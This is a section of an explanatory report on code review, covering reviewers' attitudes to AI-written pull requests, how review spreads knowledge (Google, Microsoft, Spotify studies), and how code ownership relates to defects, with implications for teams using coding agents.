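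In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 74 percent of respondents reported a moderate or significant change in how they communicate about AI-written pull requests. Of the 195 who gave a usable explanation, 28 percent described a more direct tone or less teaching. One said they could be totally blunt in reviews of AI-written code, which they described as purely transactional.

Respondents' greater reluctance to accept AI-written changes without an explanation depends on the kind of change. The table gives the share who said they were "likely" or "very likely" to accept them without one when the automated tests had passed.

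| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring said to preserve behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The refactoring row also shows how much approval can depend on who wrote the change. About half the respondents would approve a person's refactoring without asking for an explanation, and a fifth would do so for an AI's. Tests may not reveal whether a refactoring has changed some rare behaviour, so these reviewers would be relying partly on the author's word. For security-sensitive code, hardly anyone would skip the explanation for either author. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps between the human and AI figures as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, partly because the question about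 AI-written changes put more emphasis on human explanation.

Reviewers can also avoid rejecting a change by not reviewing it. Respondents most often put off AI-written pull requests that had vague or generic descriptions (65 percent), were very large (51 percent) or changed behaviour without tests (51 percent). Only 13 percent said they review AI-written pull requests last as a rule. The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review doesn't show how often they were rejected or neglected, though, because projects merged many of them unread.

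Evidence on rejection is limited. The share of pull requests merged fell at the company that doubled its output, but that figure includes human-written ones. Afroz and others, cited by Rahman and colleagues, studied 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. One-time contributors include people who wrote their own code, and some of them may have had changes rejected because of other people's low-effort AI submissions.

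### The person behind the agent

A person usually asked the agent for the change and will read the reviewer's reply. Reviewers seem to judge that person by how much work they have visibly done. Of 128 respondents who discussed this, 57 percent said they put more time and teaching into a review when the contributor had made an effort. When the code looked like unedited output from a prompt, 45 percent described a review closer to an audit.

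This seems a fair way to share out teaching, but effort is a poor guide to correctness. A reviewer who is patient with a hard-working colleague may also be reluctant to tell her to abandon the change. Reviewers also rarely know which lines came from a model, so a newcomer who wrote a clumsy function by hand could get a blunt reply meant for a machine.

Respondents were reluctant to reject newcomers. When asked about AI-assisted pull requests from newcomers who might never return, 56 percent said they would first ask the contributor to show that they understood the change. Only 13 percent would close pull requests that appeared to be unmodified AI output. Yet Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 281 project policies on AI in which closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure. They suggest that projects with many submissions may need stricter rules, and that respondents may have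 given the answer that sounded kinder. A written rule makes refusal easier, because the reviewer can point to it instead of defending a personal judgement.

The same survey suggests that reviewers can be strict without relying on reputation. When judging an AI-written pull request from a newcomer, 82 percent of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to feedback, 81 percent to evidence of testing, and only 23 percent to an active GitHub profile. Reviewers can ask any contributor for tests and explanations, whereas a profile may also reveal its owner's gender or background. Rahman and colleagues argue that stricter treatment is fair if contributors learn what is missing and how to resubmit.

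Inside a company, the developer who ran the agent is a colleague whom the reviewer will meet again. She may lose only a few minutes' work if the change is rejected, which should make rejecting it easier. But if her employer counts merged pull requests, as the company that doubled its output did, each rejection also counts against her, and the reviewer probably knows it.

Agents would also make the signals that Egelman and colleagues used less reliable. An agent can answer nine rounds of comments in minutes, so the author's shepherding time could stay short even when the review was going badly, but the reviewer would still have to read all nine replies. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 43 percent of the 128 respondents who discussed effort described strain or frustration when low-effort AI submissions left them with the checking and debugging. Because Egelman and colleagues defined pushback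 as something an author perceives, a company that wants to find bad reviews of agents' code would also need to survey its reviewers.

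## Knowledge transfer and shared code ownership

Reviewers can learn from a change even if they find nothing wrong with it. They see how a colleague solved a problem, and afterwards two people on the team could repair that code instead of one. The author can learn too, for example when a reviewer points out a function she didn't know about. Few programmers at Microsoft gave learning as their main reason for reviewing. Still, *The upper bound of information diffusion in code review* (Dorner, Mendez and colleagues, 2023) compared five interview and survey studies of code review in companies and found that people in all five expected it to spread information. The studies used terms like "learning" and "knowledge sharing" inconsistently, which is one reason the benefit is hard to measure.

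### Why Google introduced review

Sadowski and colleagues interviewed the early employee who introduced code review at Google. The employee was glad when reviewers found bugs but had mainly wanted to force developers to write code that others could understand. Google was moving from research code, which people write quickly to try out an idea, to production code that future engineers would have to read and learn from. Authors are poor judges of whether their own code is clear because they already know what it does.

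The employee also wanted more than one person to be familiar with each piece of code, so that the knowledge would be more likely to stay in the company. This is one person's recollection from years later, but it fits what the other interviewees said about education, following shared norms, preventing accidents, and controlling who can change what.

Google has two approval rules that serve these aims. The ownership rule requires an owner of a file to approve any change that an outsider makes to it. The readability rule requires someone certified in the programming language to write or approve the change. Suppose a developer on the billing team has no Java certificate and wants to fix a Java file that belongs to the tax team. She needs approval from an owner of the file and from a certified Java reviewer, who can be the same person. If she edits her own team's file in a language she is certified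 in, she meets both rules herself and needs only one colleague to approve the change.

The readability rule makes code look familiar to people who haven't worked on it, and the ownership rule means that someone who knows the file reviews every outside edit. When an owner changes her own files, neither rule ensures that a second person understands the change. That depends on how carefully her colleague reads it.

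### Counting the files people have seen

Rigby and Bird made the first attempt to measure how far review spreads knowledge. Earlier researchers had estimated a developer's expertise by counting the different files she had edited. Rigby and Bird added the files she had reviewed:

files known = files edited or reviewed, counting each file once

The median developer on Chromium OS edited 24 files, reviewed 38, and knew 43 through editing, reviewing or both. These medians imply that about 19 files were both edited and reviewed, though each median may come from a different developer. Review raised the number of files known from 24 to 43, an increase of 79 percent. The increase was 66 percent on Android, 100 percent at Bing, 122 percent at Office and 150 percent at SQL Server.

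Android's figure is the lowest partly because many of its contributors make one small change and leave. More than half had edited fewer than five files. But excluding everyone who had edited five or fewer doesn't raise the figure. The median developer among the rest edited 16 files and knew 25, an increase of 56 percent.

"Knowing" a file here means only that the developer edited it or took part in reviewing a change to it. This includes someone who corrected one line of a 2,000-line file or approved a change without reading it. The measure also doesn't account for forgetting. Rigby and Bird left out changes to more than ten files, which removes some of the least plausible cases. Dorner and colleagues objected that they knew of no evidence that seeing files in review reliably makes developers more fluent in the code.

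Sadowski and colleagues repeated the count at Google for employees' first 18 months. The number of files employees had seen rose with time at the company and was clearly larger than the number they had edited. The rise alone is weak evidence of learning, because a running count of different files can't go down.

### Fewer comments with experience

Sadowski and colleagues also found that developers who had joined Google within the past year typically got more than twice as many comments per change as people who had been there longer. The researchers suggested that reviewers need to ask fewer questions as developers get to know the codebase, and took this as support for the idea that the educational side of review benefits developers over time.

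This is a better sign of learning than a count of files, because it concerns what people do after they have been reviewed. But it doesn't show that they learned from the reviews. A newcomer who gets eight comments per change in the first month and three per change two years later could have learned from the documentation or a colleague instead. Reviewers may also comment less on senior colleagues' changes out of deference, and the newcomers whose code drew the most comments may have been more likely to leave. A company could test the effect of reviews by randomly assigning some newcomers more thorough ones and comparing the code both groups write a year later.

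### How far information could travel

Dorner and colleagues calculated the furthest that information could spread through code review. They took four weeks of review records from Microsoft, Spotify and the hotel-search company Trivago, and treated each review as a conversation connecting everyone who took part. They then simulated how a piece of information would spread from one person through those conversations.

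Suppose Ana and Ben take part in a review on Monday, and Ben and Carla take part in another on Tuesday. Ana's knowledge can reach Carla through Ben, but Carla's can't reach Ana, because Monday's review has already ended. Earlier models ignored the order of reviews, so they showed information spreading much further than it could.

The researchers assumed that people remember everything from every review and pass all of it on at every opportunity. In *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025), Dorner and Mendez later ran the simulation on three open-source projects led by companies: Android, the code editor Visual Studio Code, and React, a library for building web pages. They also corrected Microsoft's median distance from eight reviews to nine.

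| Where | People | Share of people the median participant could reach | Median number of reviews between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 37,103 | 30% | 9 |
| Spotify | 1,730 | 72% | 4 |
| Trivago | 364 | 72% | 3 |
| Android | 1,793 | 53% | 3 |
| Visual Studio Code | 162 | 45% | 1 |
| React | 64 | 39% | 1 |

The last column apparently covers only pairs of people connected by a chain of reviews, since the median participant in React couldn't reach most of the others. According to the summary of the 2023 study, information can typically travel between two people in under five reviews and under five days, but the median time at Microsoft was more than 14 days.

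These results are an upper bound, and information probably spreads much less in practice. If people pass something on 90 percent of the time, it survives a chain of nine reviews 39 percent of the time. If they do so half the time, it survives about once in 500 attempts. Information can take several routes at once, so the real odds are better, but they fall quickly with distance. The Microsoft data probably also include some automated accounts, which can connect people who never communicated. One account took part in 8,249 reviews in four weeks, or about 50 per working hour.

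The simulation also leaves out learning from reviews that have ended, although Google's developers use the review tool to look up the history of old changes. In a study at Microsoft that Bacchelli and Bird cite, Sutherland and Venolia found that review discussions mainly explain the reasons for a design. Those reasons are hard to recover from the code alone, so old reviews may be useful long after the participants have forgotten them.

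Dorner, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify*, set out a plan to look for information that did spread. They would collect the links that people add by hand from one review to another, on the assumption that a link shows somebody carried information across. They would then compare the two reviews' participants, teams and parts of the software. For participants and teams, the comparison is:

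similarity = number in both reviews ÷ number in either review

If Ana, Ben and Carla took part in one review and Carla and Dan in the other, the similarity is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Lower values mean the information spread further. This measure is closer to real behaviour than the simulation, but the plan sets no threshold for concluding that review fails to spread information, so almost any result could count as support. The measure would also miss anything a reviewer learned and used without adding a link.

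### Ownership and defects

If many people know a piece of code, many people can work on it. One senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird that review "makes people less protective about their code". But studies of ownership suggest a risk, since components with many occasional authors tend to have more defects.

Ownership in these studies means how much of the work on a component one person did:

ownership = changes the person made to the component ÷ all changes to the component

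A component's main author is the person who made the largest share of its changes, and anyone who made less than 5 percent is a minor contributor. If Ana made 60 of a component's 100 changes, Ben 30, Carla 4, and Dan and Eve 3 each, then Ana is the main author with a 60 percent share, and Carla, Dan and Eve are minor contributors.

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) applied this measure to Windows Vista and Windows 7. Components with many minor contributors had more faults before release and more failures after it, and the main author's share was also related to both. An earlier report, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), had found similar relationships of varying strength in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser. When other researchers repeated the analysis on open-source Java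 projects, using smaller units of code, the results cast doubt on whether ownership affects quality in general.

Minor contributors may cause defects because they don't know the code. But a component that keeps breaking may also attract people from other teams to fix it, and a component that everybody depends on will have both more outside contributors and more ways to fail. Google's ownership rule is a sensible precaution under any of these explanations, since outsiders can still edit the code as long as an owner checks their work.

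The result also depends on how researchers measure ownership. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) compares the two usual methods, counting changes and counting lines. If Ana's 60 changes had five lines each and Ben's 30 had 40, Ana would be the main author by changes and Ben by lines.

### Counting reviewers as owners

Neither method gives credit for review. A senior developer who reviews most of the changes to a component but writes few of them counts as a minor contributor. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, therefore calculated a second share, for reviewing. In one version, everyone who reviewed a change gets an equal part of the credit for it:

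review ownership = sum of (1 ÷ number of reviewers) over the changes the person reviewed ÷ all changes to the component

Suppose Dan made 3 of the 100 changes, was the only reviewer of 10 others, and was one of two reviewers of another 10. His review ownership is (10 + 5) ÷ 100, or 15 percent, so he is a minor author but a major reviewer. The other version gives reviewers credit in proportion to how many comments they wrote.

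The researchers studied six releases of Qt and the cloud-computing software OpenStack, using only components in which every change had been reviewed. In the six months before a release, 67 to 86 percent of a component's contributors wrote none of its changes but helped review 21 to 39 percent of them. Counting reviews as well as authorship turned 13 to 58 percent of the minor contributors into major ones.

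Components with no defects after release tended to have a large share of people who wrote little but reviewed a lot. Defective components tended to have many people who had written and reviewed little. The link between having many such people and defects remained strong after the researchers controlled for the component's size and how much and how widely its code had changed.

This fits the replication by Krutauz and colleagues, in which the number of minor authors was one of the few measures directly linked to defects, while most review measures added little. It also suggests that a team can let many people work on a component if they get to know it through review. The evidence that reviewing gave people that knowledge is weaker, because projects trust experienced people with reviews. Between 18 and 50 percent of those who only reviewed a component were official core team members, who may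 have known the code for years.

### Lessons for agents

When a reviewer tells a human author that the project already has a function for rounding currency, the author will probably remember it next time. An agent won't know this on its next task unless somebody records it, for example in an instruction file that the agent reads before starting work. Otherwise, the reviewer may have to write the same comment on ten changes.

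Unlike a remembered lesson, a recorded one can reach every agent on the project at once and remain after the reviewer leaves the company. But this works only for lessons that people can write down clearly. "Use the shared rounding function" is easy to record, but it is hard to write down an experienced developer's sense of which parts of the code that handles tax are fragile. Somebody must also update the instructions when the project replaces the function.

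The number of comments per change would become a poor measure of learning, since it might fall because the agent's instructions improved or the company bought a better model. The developer who invoked the agent may have learned nothing, especially if she pasted each comment into the agent and merged the result.

### Whether reviewing alone can build knowledge

Writing code forces a developer to decide how each part should work and to find out why her first attempt failed. If an agent writes the code, developers have to learn it by reading, either before they submit the change for review or as reviewers.

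Rigby and Bird's measure makes this look like a small loss. If the median Chromium OS developer stopped editing files and never read her agent's code, but reviewed as much as before, she would still count as knowing 38 of the 43 files. The measure treats reviewing a file as equal to writing it, so it can't show what she lost.

A reviewer's total of files seen can rise even when people read less carefully. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers came to approve far more pull requests without comment. Each approval would add any new files to that total, so reviewers would seem to know more of the code than before.

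Some evidence suggests that people learn from reviewing. At Microsoft, reviewers who had reviewed a file more often wrote more useful comments on it. There is similar evidence from people in Qt and OpenStack who wrote little code but reviewed a lot. But these reviewers also wrote code elsewhere, and they could usually question an author who had thought the change through. These findings don't show what happens to a reviewer who rarely writes code and whose colleagues can't explain their own changes.

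Google's aim of having two people familiar with each piece of code is easier to check. Agarwal and colleagues found that about half of merged human-written pull requests involved a second person, but only a quarter of agents' pull requests involved anyone besides the invoking developer. For some of the agents' other pull requests, there may be nobody who knows the code, since a developer can merge an agent's work without reading it. These figures count people who took part, so they too are an upper limit on how many understood the change.

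Dorner and Mendez expect AI to erode developers' understanding of code because it may produce code and reviews that suit machines better than human readers. They also expect it to erode accountability and trust, and think this may end code review as we know it. They present this as a prediction and did not measure any of it in their simulation. But their first worry follows from Google's original reason for review, which was to make authors write code that other people could understand. That pressure weakens if the only reader is a model. Agents may still write clear code if instructed to, but fewer people would notice when they don't.

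An experiment could test whether reviewing builds as much knowledge as writing. Researchers could assign developers at random to write changes to an unfamiliar component, to review a colleague's changes to it, or to review an agent's. A month later, everyone would fix the same fault in that component without AI help. If the reviewers were as fast and accurate as the writers, a team could leave the writing to agents without losing much knowledge. If they did much worse, it would make sense for developers to keep writing some of the code they are responsible for.

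How ownership is measured matters more immediately to teams that require approval from owners. Suppose an agent made 60 of the 100 changes to a component and Ana merged them all, but commented on only six. By the usual measure, she owns 60 percent of the component. If the team treats her as a reviewer of the agent's work and counts only the changes she commented on, her share is 6 percent, and the component may have no main author. Under the ownership rule, Ana would still have to approve every outside change, even though she may know the code no better than the person proposing it.
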